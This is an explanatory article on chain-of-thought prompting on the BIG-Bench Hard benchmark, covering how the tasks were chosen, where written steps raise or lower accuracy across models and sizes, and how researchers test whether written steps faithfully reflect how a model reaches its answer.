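# Chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard, and whether the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer

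## BIG-Bench Hard, step-by-step prompting and what it means for steps to be faithful

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of 23 tasks for testing language models. When researchers put it together in 2022, no model had beaten the average human rater on any of the tasks. The same researchers then had models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and scores on many of the tasks rose. These steps, called a *chain of thought*, read like a record of how the model reached its answer, but they may not be one. Researchers have been trying to find out since, often using BBH tasks.

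### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the model's training task as predicting the next word in a sequence. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a program picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The words the model has produced therefore serve as input, just as the user's words do. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives an example in which "sat" is the most likely word after "The cat". If the program always picks the most likely word, the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same sentence.

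A written step can matter because it becomes part of the model's input. If a model working through a logic problem writes "not True is False", it can use that result in later steps without working it out again. As Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) point out in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, each step can draw on the prompt and earlier steps, but not on later ones. Whether a later step does use an earlier one is an empirical question.

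There is also a theoretical reason to expect steps to help. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, and this limits how much sequential computation can go into a single token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) starts from proofs that a standard transformer cannot solve some quite simple problems if it must answer at once, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected. Intermediate tokens raise this limit by an amount that depends on how many the model may write. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates) can solve with T gates. Replacing layers with steps can take many steps, though. For one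 task, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a one-layer model needs a chain that grows in proportion to the problem's size parameter.

These are theorems about what some setting of a network's weights could compute. They leave open what a trained model does with its steps.

### From BIG-bench to the 23 tasks

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, was a community effort. According to Kearns, 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from physics and biology to logic puzzles and social bias. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues cut this down to the tasks that still defeated the models of the day. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the filters. Suzgun's team dropped every task with

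- more than three subtasks,
- fewer than 103 examples,
- no score from human raters to compare with,
- answers that a program could not mark as multiple choice or by exact match, or
- a best reported model score above the average human rater's.

That left 23 tasks. The last filter kept only those on which the models of the time scored below the average human rater, a lower bar than the best rater. Because the filter selected tasks by model performance and not by a theory of reasoning, BBH includes film recommendation as well as multi-step arithmetic.

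The team sampled up to 250 questions per task, or per subtask where a task had several, for a total of 6,511. Three tasks had fewer than 250: causal judgement (187), sarcasm detection (178) and a set of questions about a table of penguins (146). Some papers count 27 tasks instead of 23. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) does so because its version of the dataset splits logical deduction and the tracking of swapped objects into three tasks each, according to the number of objects in the puzzle. The questions are the same, but an average over 27 tasks gives each of these two puzzles about two and a half times the weight it has in an average over 23.

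Schaeffer and colleagues sort the tasks into two loose groups. A fixed procedure can solve the algorithmic tasks without outside knowledge. For example, one Boolean question asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". The inner part, "not not True", is True, and the remaining "not" makes the whole expression False. The language tasks draw on knowledge of English or of the world. One of them, hyperbaton, asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order, such as "rubber terrible ship" or "terrible rubber ship" (the second is correct). Native speakers get this right without being able to state a rule, so it is not obvious what useful intermediate steps would look like.

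The accuracy expected from random guessing also varies by task. Guessing gets about half the Boolean questions right, while some questions about coloured objects offer 18 colours to choose from. A score of 50% is therefore no better than chance on the Boolean questions but well above chance on those with 18 options.

### Getting a model to write steps

In *answer-only prompting*, which some papers call direct prompting, the model gives its final answer with no written steps. It is the baseline for everything that follows.

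*Chain-of-thought prompting* goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It was already common to put a few solved questions in the prompt for the model to imitate. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought, the written steps leading to the answer, between each question and its answer. One example concerns a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Where the old format gives only "11", the new one first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples, which the team wrote by hand, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model went from about 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models far below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

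Two of the paper's control experiments help explain why the method works. In one, the examples put the chain of thought after the answer, so the chain could not influence the answer. In the other, the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens to compute over but no content. Both variants did about as well as answer-only prompting, so the steps seem to help only when they have content and come before the answer. But this result is about average accuracy, and many individual answers could still be unaffected by the steps written before them.

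For BBH, Suzgun's team wrote three worked examples per task and placed them before each test question. In the sample that Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce, the worked solution opens with "Let's think step by step". The phrase comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which found that the phrase alone could provide much of the benefit of worked examples. Their procedure runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by the phrase, and the model continues with a chain of thought. The second prompt consists of the question, that chain and a closing formula such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. The experimenters paste the model's own text back into its input, which makes the loop described earlier easy to see.

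On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, the phrase raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Using eight worked examples instead raised it to 93.0%. Kojima and colleagues also tried the phrase on two BIG-bench tasks that later became part of BBH, date understanding and the tracking of three swapped objects, and accuracy rose by around 20 percentage points on each. The phrase did not improve accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions.

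Newer systems need no such prompt. OpenAI released the first of its *reasoning models*, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers followed. According to Højer, developers first train a model on many step-by-step solutions and then use reinforcement learning, training by reward, to encourage long chains of thought. Alibaba's Qwen models place the chain between special tags before the answer. A bare question therefore no longer guarantees an answer without steps, and experimenters who want the old baseline from a reasoning model have to suppress the chain.

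### Accuracy gain, validity, reliance and disclosure

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to do so would not need the explanation.

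*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to written steps. Dividing the question of faithfulness into parts helps, because people often take evidence for one part as evidence for another.

*Accuracy gain* is the difference, over a set of questions, between a model's accuracy with written steps and its accuracy without them. *Validity* means that each step follows from the ones before it, regardless of what process produced the steps. *Reliance* is how much the answer changes when someone changes the steps. *Disclosure* is whether the steps mention the factors that influenced the answer. From here on, faithfulness covers reliance and disclosure, but not validity or accuracy gain.

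Written steps can be correct without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt contains the expression "not ( True and not False ) or True", and someone has left a line from the answer key below it, "Answer: True". The model writes that not False is True, that True and True is True, that not True is False, and that False or True is True. It concludes that the expression is True.

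The answer is correct and the steps are valid. An experimenter deletes the steps and asks for the answer alone, and the model still answers True. She then restores the steps with a mistake in the last one, so that they end in False, and the model still answers True. Neither test shows any sign that the model relies on the steps. When she removes the leftover answer-key line and asks again without steps, the model answers False. The line had determined the answer, and the steps never mention it, so they fail on disclosure too. The question also adds nothing to the accuracy gain, since the model was right with or without steps while the line was in place. If the model had also written that the answer key gives True, it would have passed on disclosure but still failed on reliance.

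On this account, the steps are a *post-hoc rationalisation*, text that supports an answer the model had already reached. Lanham and colleagues stress that the steps coming before the answer on the page does not mean they caused it. They also found that, on real tasks, a model's answers can depend on the steps even when the steps barely improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions from China's civil-service exam, the steps changed the model's answers more often than on six of the seven other tasks, but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

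A model's answer can also agree with its written steps without depending on them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has models write an intermediate structure, such as a trace of a program's run, from which a fixed rule yields a decision. The weaker of its two scores is the share of cases in which the model's own decision matches the rule's. A model could score well on this by reaching its decision from the question through a shortcut that happens to agree with the trace. The stronger score also requires the decision to follow the trace when the experimenters alter it.

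Liu and colleagues measure dependence inside the chain as well as at its end. For each step, they identify its support, a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. They then split the total information D that the model draws from earlier steps into two sums, D = D₁ + D₂. D₂ is the information from each step's support, and D₁ is any further information the model takes from the rest of the chain once the support is known. The ratio D₁/D is the unfaithful share. It measures faithfulness by degree, as was asked for by Jacovi and Goldberg, who thought strict faithfulness was a "unicorn" unlikely ever to be found. In mathematical and multi-hop questions, the unfaithfulness scores were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, which is some reason not to infer faithfulness from a benchmark score.

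*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests like these only compare a model's outputs with each other, so they measure self-consistency rather than the inner process that the definition refers to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same model. It seems fair to treat a failed test as stronger evidence than a passed one. If the answer stays the same however the steps are altered, the model didn't need them to reach it. A changed answer shows that the steps had some influence, but they may leave out other influences.

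### Three things people mean by genuine reasoning

Wei and colleagues declined to say whether their models were actually reasoning. Others have claimed more confidently that models do or do not reason, and much of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Højer, who surveys how the word is used, finds that one influential review defines reasoning as logical and systematic thought but later includes an informal kind based on intuition and experience.

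Some people who say a model reasons mean that it follows *a valid procedure*. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains that this is hard to rule out because logical validity doesn't depend on content, so a system might reason in this sense even if it had no beliefs about the things it reasons over. The essay still doubts that imitating worked examples can match a theorem prover, and it recommends using the word "reason" with care. Researchers can test for this kind of reasoning by checking the model's written steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which a Google model had reached the right answer to a word problem, and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound and the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. For Boolean expressions, a short program can check the steps.

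Others use "reasoning" to mean a skill that carries over to new cases. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) contrasts this flexible reasoning with pattern matching, and reviews evidence that language models lean towards the latter. For instance, models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and small format changes can shift accuracy a great deal. One test is to change a problem while preserving its logic. Højer formalises this by measuring how much such a change shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Another test is to use longer problems. Wei and colleagues gave their models worked examples that joined the last letters of two-word names, then asked for names of three and four words. Answer-only prompting failed, but the largest models solved many of the longer names when they wrote out steps, though fewer than the two-word ones.

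Højer draws a sceptical conclusion from this. He describes a language model as a mapping from a text to probabilities for the next token, trained to reproduce regularities in data, with nothing in it that enforces logic. The description is accurate, but it does not fully support his conclusion, because it would also fit a program that evaluated every Boolean expression correctly and printed the result one token at a time. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not determine their results. Failure on the tests also distinguishes models from people less clearly than one might expect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people, too, handle everyday causal problems by matching patterns, because it suits the problems they usually meet.

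In the remaining sense, steps are faithful if they *cause the answer*. This is the same property as reliance, and researchers can test it by cutting the chain short, planting an error in it, or changing one step, then checking whether the answer changes to match. It is independent of the other two senses. A model that always copied the last line of its chain into the answer would pass perfectly, even if that line were absurd. A model could also work out the right value by a sound method while processing the question, before writing anything, and the evidence of this would be in the network's activations.

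## Which BIG-Bench Hard tasks gain from written steps

Suzgun's team tested three language models from 2022 on the 23 tasks: Google's PaLM, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was tuned to follow instructions, and OpenAI's Codex, which was trained heavily on program code. When the models wrote out steps, PaLM scored above the average human rater on 10 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to Synced's news report on the paper, *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*.

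Those counts don't show how large the gains were or which tasks they came from. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the team's data and found that Codex gained more from written steps than the other two models. Its scores improved greatly on the algorithmic tasks, which raised its average, but improved only modestly or fell on the language tasks. Schaeffer's team cites separate research in which models trained on a lot of code reasoned better. Training on code may explain Codex's larger gains, but the three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

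### Flan-PaLM's scores, task by task

*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a later Google paper on a fine-tuning method, lists BBH scores by task for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions. Wei's team used the prompts from Suzgun's team, in which a few of the worked examples contained errors. The table shows most of the scores for the 540-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

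| Task | Answer only | With steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 59.6 | 100.0 | +40.4 |
| Object counting | 55.6 | 88.4 | +32.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.4 | 32.8 | +32.4 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 32.4 | 64.0 | +31.6 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 67.2 | 81.6 | +14.4 |
| Temporal sequences | 76.4 | 89.2 | +12.8 |
| Penguins in a table | 56.8 | 69.2 | +12.4 |
| Navigate | 67.2 | 78.0 | +10.8 |
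| Sports understanding | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 |
| Movie recommendation | 84.0 | 86.0 | +2.0 |
| Word sorting | 32.8 | 34.8 | +2.0 |
| Translation error detection | 54.4 | 48.4 | −6.0 |
| Snarks | 83.1 | 75.8 | −7.3 |
| Pronoun disambiguation | 76.0 | 64.8 | −11.2 |
| Ruin names | 80.8 | 63.2 | −17.6 |
| Average of all 27 | 57.8 | 65.8 | +8.0 |

*Web of lies* asks whether the last person in a chain of claims is truthful. Suppose Ana tells the truth, Ben says that Ana lies, and Cal says that Ben lies. Then Ben is lying, so Cal is telling the truth. Each verdict depends only on the one before it. A model that writes the verdicts down in order makes one easy inference at a time, while a model that answers at once has to work through the whole chain in a single pass through its layers. Guessing gets half the questions right, and Flan-PaLM's answer-only score was not far above that. With written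 steps, it got every question right. The steps must therefore have made a difference on at least two questions in five, which it got right with them and wrong without them.

*Object counting* gives a list of things and asks how many are of a certain kind. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question that lists three plums, two peaches, an orange, an apple, a pepper and a violin, and asks for the number of fruits, which is 7. Any large model can exclude the violin, but keeping a running total while sorting the items is harder. A model that writes the total down doesn't have to track it internally.

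*Multistep arithmetic* is plain calculation with brackets and negative numbers. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the model must evaluate ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). The left bracket comes to −163 and the right one to 65, so the result is −228. A guess is very unlikely to be right, and Flan-PaLM scored 0.4% when it gave only the answer, or one correct answer in 250. With written steps, it got about a third right. It still got the rest wrong, since one slip anywhere in a long calculation is enough to spoil the result.

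The tasks at the bottom of the table have no procedure to write out. In *Ruin names*, the model picks the funny one from several one-character edits of the name of a film, band or artist, such as "Star Warts" for "Star Wars". In *Snarks*, it picks the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences. In the pair "Good idea, leaving at dawn to beat the traffic" and "Good idea, leaving at five to beat the traffic", the second is sarcastic. People see the joke before they can explain it. A model that has to explain itself first may produce a poor explanation and then base its answer partly on it. This is a plausible reason for the losses, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

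Some of the losses are also less certain than others. Snarks has only 178 questions, so its drop is just 13 answers and could be largely chance. The drop on ruin names is 44 answers out of 250, which is too large to be chance. A rough check comes from Wei, Hou and colleagues, who retested the same model after a short round of symbol tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary strings such as "foo" and "bar". The tuned model gained from steps on snarks (71.9 to 77.5) and pronoun disambiguation (74.4 to 79.2), where it had lost before tuning. It lost again on ruin names, from 82.0 to 59.2. The large gains changed little, and the model again scored 100% on web of lies.

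Few individual tasks therefore gain close to the average of 8 points. Web of lies, object counting, multistep arithmetic and the three tracking tasks, six of the 27 tasks counted in the appendix, account for about four fifths of the net gain. If each puzzle with three versions counted as one task, the average gain would be about 7.5 points.

Some algorithmic tasks also showed little or no gain. Accuracy barely changed on word sorting, moved by less than 5 points in either direction on the three versions of logical deduction, and fell by about 7 points on Boolean expressions.

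### Model size and the dispute over emergence

Wei, Hou and colleagues ran the same prompts on smaller versions of Flan-PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. They also tested a second 62-billion-parameter model, whose original training had continued to 1.3 trillion tokens instead of stopping at 780 billion. Each cell gives the answer-only score and then the score with steps.

| Task | 8B | 62B | 62B, longer training | 540B |
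|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 51.6 → 49.6 | 48.4 → 89.6 | 48.8 → 95.2 | 59.6 → 100.0 |
| Object counting | 32.0 → 29.2 | 51.2 → 48.8 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 55.6 → 88.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.8 → 0.8 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 0.8 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 32.8 |
| Ruin names | 42.4 → 28.0 | 64.0 → 48.4 | 64.4 → 74.0 | 80.8 → 63.2 |
| Average of all 27 | 36.2 → 30.5 | 47.1 → 44.9 | 50.5 → 54.4 | 57.8 → 65.8 |

Written steps lowered the average score of the smallest model, the 8B, by almost 6 points. Some of this loss probably has little to do with reasoning. On hyperbaton, a choice between two adjective orders, the model's accuracy dropped from 62.4% to 32.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of its chains probably never reached an answer that the marking program could read.

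Answer-only scores on multistep arithmetic stayed at 2% or below at every model size, even though the largest model was almost seventy times larger than the smallest. Larger models did better only when they wrote out the steps. The effect of written steps also depends on more than model size. They lowered the average score of one 62B model by 2 points and raised the other's by 4. The longer-trained 62B model also gained on ruin names, so written steps don't always hurt performance on that task, although they lowered the largest model's score.

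Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it, with no gradual improvement that would have predicted it. In 2022 chain-of-thought prompting looked like a clear case. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) summarise that year's claims in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. Wei, Wang and colleagues reported the threshold near 100 billion parameters, and also that written steps hurt most models below 10 billion. Suzgun's team found that the gain grew with scale and was zero or negative for the smaller InstructGPT models.

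*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, makes the best-known objection, which is that the jump may come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole problem right with probability p¹⁰. That is 11% for p = 0.8, 35% for p = 0.9 and 90% for p = 0.99. A model that improved steadily at single steps would therefore seem to learn to solve the problem quite suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism applies to their own BBH scores, for which they kept exact match to allow comparison with earlier results.

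The objection fits multistep arithmetic well. A score that measured how close each answer came to the correct number might show slow progress where exact match shows scores near zero. The objection does less to explain the gap between prompts with and without written steps. On the same arithmetic questions, under the same scoring rule, Flan-PaLM 540B got 0.4% without steps and 32.8% with them. Three model sizes are also too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise.

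The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still says that chain of thought works only in sufficiently large models, but adds that the size needed is shrinking, partly because developers now fine-tune models to write such chains.

### Gains in mathematics and symbolic tasks

The pattern in BBH scores might have been an accident of how Suzgun's team chose the tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing for those that compared chain-of-thought with answer-only prompting on the same model and dataset. They found 110 such papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best-performing prompt of each kind.

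*To CoT or not to CoT?* sorts its comparisons of accuracy with and without written steps into 14 categories. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across all the other categories together, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. BBH, which the paper classes as a mixed dataset, had the largest gain outside the top three categories. The paper attributes this gain to the many BBH tasks that need algorithms, arithmetic or logic. Navigate, for instance, reads like a question about space but mainly requires counting steps.

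Published results can be selective, so the team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets itself. The prompts included no worked examples, only an instruction either to reason step by step or to answer immediately.

| Type of task | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 73.0 | 74.0 |

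Soft reasoning here means problems in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries. The knowledge row includes MMLU, a large set of exam questions on 57 subjects. The team split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from written steps. The sign is a crude marker, and some questions may be counted only because the model wrote out a calculation. Still, the result explains why a subject like business benefits from steps, since many business questions are sums about money.

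On BBH, which the study classed as symbolic, written steps raised GPT-4o's score from 64.5% to 84.6%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.6% to 62.8%. It has about as many parameters as the smallest Flan-PaLM, whose average had dropped by almost 6 points. The prompts differed, so the comparison is not clean, but 8 billion parameters were clearly no longer too few for steps to help. The older Llama 2 7B still lost 2 points.

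Sprague and colleagues tested what the steps contribute by separating planning from execution on two sets of word problems and two sets of logic problems. The model first turned each question into a formal plan, which was a Python program for the word problems and a set of logical formulas for the logic problems. It then either stated the plan's result immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover ran the plan instead. In most cases, having a plan explained only a small part of the gain. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, but the external program usually executed the plan better than the model did.

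*Chain of Code* found something similar on BBH itself. Li and colleagues had an OpenAI model write a program for each question. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model supplied the results of the others, such as a test of whether a plum is a fruit. This method scored 84% on BBH, 12 points more than chain-of-thought prompting, and came close to 100% on several tasks, including multistep arithmetic. For tasks like these, the written steps seem to serve as working memory for a calculation that the model can set up but can't complete without writing it out.

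That account doesn't cover StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts but little calculation. Steps gave significant gains on it for 9 of the 14 models. Its makers designed it to reward methods that break a question into parts. The finding that steps rarely help elsewhere is about chains that models write when a prompt asks for them, so it is weaker evidence about models that have had long training in how to use a chain.

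### What the instruction adds to newer models

The gain has become harder to measure because many models now write steps even when not asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data full of worked solutions, and says it is unclear whether models specialised in reasoning still benefit from being told to write steps. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit was negligible for such models and largest for older or smaller models that do not reason unprompted.

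Ariel's team suspected that part of this pattern came from the baseline. If a model writes out its reasoning when asked only for the answer, its "answer-only" score already includes some of the benefit of steps, and the measured gain shrinks. The team found 20 published comparisons with an answer-only baseline, and in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from doing this. Sprague's team did check for this problem and reported that its models' direct answers began within the first 60 characters.

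The new study therefore used two baselines. In the *requested* baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. In the *forced* baseline, the experimenters started the model's reply with the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. The third condition added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The experimenters ran all three conditions on 25 of the 27 BBH tasks, with 28 openly available models of up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off.

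When asked for only the answer to a BBH question, the 28 models wrote more than 16 tokens 32% of the time on average. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, because some models just restate the question. A language model used to judge the replies found a step towards the answer in 44% of the long ones and almost none of the short ones.

Written steps still produced large gains on BBH. For the 28 smaller models, the median gain was 20.5 points over the requested baseline and 23.7 over the forced one. Qwen4-Max scored 92.0% with steps, 84.0% when asked for the answer alone and 75.9% when forced, a gain of 8 or 16 points depending on the baseline. Its scores come from only 100 questions, four per task, but all three conditions used the same questions.

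Scoring mattered as much as the baseline did. The medians above are based on counting any reply that contains the right answer as correct. When the team accepted only answers in the exact format that the prompt specified, the median gains fell to between 11 and 12 points. In a side experiment on BBH, the team put five solved questions, with answers but no steps, before the request for a bare answer. Accuracy rose by almost 22 points under strict scoring but by only 1.4 points when format was ignored, so the solved questions had mostly taught the models how to write the answer down. Worked examples with steps also teach the format, so an experimenter who compares them with a bare question under strict scoring may mistake some of the gain from formatting for a gain from reasoning.

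Ariel and colleagues found that the BBH tasks Suzgun's team had marked as algorithmic still gained more from written steps than the language tasks did. The gap was 14.5 points when gains were measured against the requested baseline and 18.2 points against the forced one. Setting format aside made little difference.

The claims about size held up less well. Within each of the eight model series tested, the models differed only in their number of parameters. On BBH, the gain from written steps rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose in four series under the requested baseline and three under the forced one. For each combination of benchmark and baseline, written steps lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series.

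Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. To get an answer-only score from such a model, an experimenter can ask for only the answer and accept that the model may reason anyway, or write the beginning of the model's answer where the interface allows it. The choice of method can double the measured gain from written steps on BBH, as it did for Qwen4-Max.

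## Evaluating Boolean expressions step by step

Written steps usually help on algorithmic tasks, and *Watch Your Steps* (2024) lists evaluating Boolean expressions as an example of such a task. But the largest Flan-PaLM model did worse on it with written steps than without them.

### The rules and the worked example

A Boolean expression combines the values True and False with the operators "not", "and" and "or", and sometimes brackets. "Not" reverses the value after it. "And" gives True only if the values on both sides are True, while "or" gives True if at least one of them is. Whatever is inside brackets comes first, then "not", then "and", then "or". Each question asks for the value of one expression.

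Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce a worked solution for "not ( ( not not True ) )", which they adapted from the prompt that Suzgun's team wrote. It opens by stating the order of operations, and then splits the expression into named parts:

1. The whole expression is Z = not ( ( A ) ), where A stands for "not not True".
2. A = not (not True) = not False = True.
3. With A filled in, Z = not ( ( True ) ) = not True = False.

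Each equals sign marks one small change, so the model never has to apply more than one operator at a time.

The order of operations matters more in "True or False and False" than in this example, where "not" is the only operator. In the same format, Z = True or A, where A = False and False. A is False, so Z = True or False = True. Someone who reads strictly from left to right gets True from "True or False" and then False from "True and False", which is wrong.

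This mistake can be hard to detect from a score. Of the eight ways to assign True and False in "a or b and c", reading from left to right gives the wrong value in only two, when a is True and c is False. It never gives the wrong value for "a and b or c". A model that had not learned the order of operations could therefore score well above 50%. Kearns complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, and here a model could clearly score well without having the general capability.

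### Scores with and without steps

The table below gives accuracy on Boolean expressions in per cent. The scores for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, come from Li and colleagues, and those for Flan-PaLM come from Wei, Hou and colleagues. For these scores, the prompt contained three worked examples, with or without steps. The last two rows come from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023). Their prompts contained no worked examples, and either included "Let's think step by step" or gave no instruction. PaLM 2-L and text-bison are both Google models, but only text-bison was trained to follow instructions.

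| Model | Without steps or instruction | With steps or instruction | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 88 | 89 | +1 | 0.4 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 86.4 | 79.6 | −6.8 | 2.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B, symbol-tuned | 85.2 | 83.2 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 46.8 | 44.4 | −2.4 | 0.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | 71.6 | 84.4 | +12.8 | 3.5 |
| text-bison | 70.8 | 63.6 | −7.2 | 1.7 |

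The average human rater scored 79% on this task, and the best rater 100%. Both text-davinci-003 and the largest Flan-PaLM beat the average rater without writing any steps.

The last column compares each change with the variation expected from chance. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 250 questions, this is about 2.2 points for a score of 86.4% and 2.5 points for 79.6%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.5²), or about 3.3 points, so Flan-PaLM's loss of 6.8 points is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 24. Wei, Hou and colleagues list 27 tasks for this model, so one such gap would be unsurprising even if writing out steps made no difference on any of them.

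This calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both used the same 250 questions. Flan-PaLM answered 216 correctly without steps and 199 with steps. Because the questions are the same, only those that one run got right and the other got wrong matter for the gap, and the standard error, counted in questions, is roughly the square root of their number. The totals don't determine how many such questions there were. If adding steps made 17 correct answers wrong and corrected none, the gap is about four standard errors. If it corrected all 34 earlier mistakes and made 51 correct answers wrong, the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors.

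The symbol-tuned version of the model answered only five fewer questions correctly, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Worked examples with steps seem to have given these large models no measurable gain on Boolean expressions, and it is unclear whether the loss is real.

A 2022 rule of thumb from Wei, Wang and colleagues helps explain the lack of gain. In their experience, written steps help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and answer-only accuracy rises little with model size. The last condition does not hold for Boolean expressions, where Flan-PaLM's answer-only accuracy rose from 46.8% at 8 billion parameters to 77.2% for the longer-trained 62-billion model and 86.4% at 540 billion. On multistep arithmetic, where written steps helped a great deal, its answer-only accuracy never exceeded 2%.

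### How much depends on the wording

PaLM 2-L's gain of 12.8 points is too large to put down to chance, but it isn't a clean measure of what steps contribute. With no instruction, the model was free to write steps or not, and some of its answers may have been in a form that the marking program couldn't read. On the web of lies task, PaLM 2-L scored only 3.2% when its answer began with "Let's solve the problem." This is far below chance, so most of those replies probably contained no readable answer. The same opening gave 70.8% on Boolean expressions, so the problem can't have been nearly as bad there, but some of the 12.8 points could still come from formatting.

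Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tried a longer request to work the problem out step by step and be sure of the answer. PaLM 2-L scored 75.6% with this wording, almost 9 points lower than with "Let's think step by step". Text-bison did better with the longer wording, scoring 80.0% compared with 63.6% for the short one, a gap of about four standard errors. Compared with not asking for steps, the longer wording raised text-bison's score by 9 points and the short one lowered it by 7, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of whether asking for steps helps.

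The study aimed to find better instructions automatically. One language model proposed instructions, another answered questions with each of them, and the first model received the scores before proposing more. For each BBH task, the team used a fifth of the questions for this search and kept the rest for testing. The instruction found for text-bison on Boolean expressions is a correctly solved expression, "Not (not False) and not not False is False", and contains no request for reasoning.

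On the 200 test questions, text-bison scored 87.0% when the question came after this solved expression, which gives an answer but no steps. It scored 68.5% with nothing before the question and 61.5% with "Let's think step by step". A prompt that contains no reasoning can therefore greatly improve accuracy on this task, perhaps because the example shows the model what kind of reply to give. The result doesn't show that steps are useless to the model, since it was free to write its own and may have done so.

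### Right answers from guesses and mistakes

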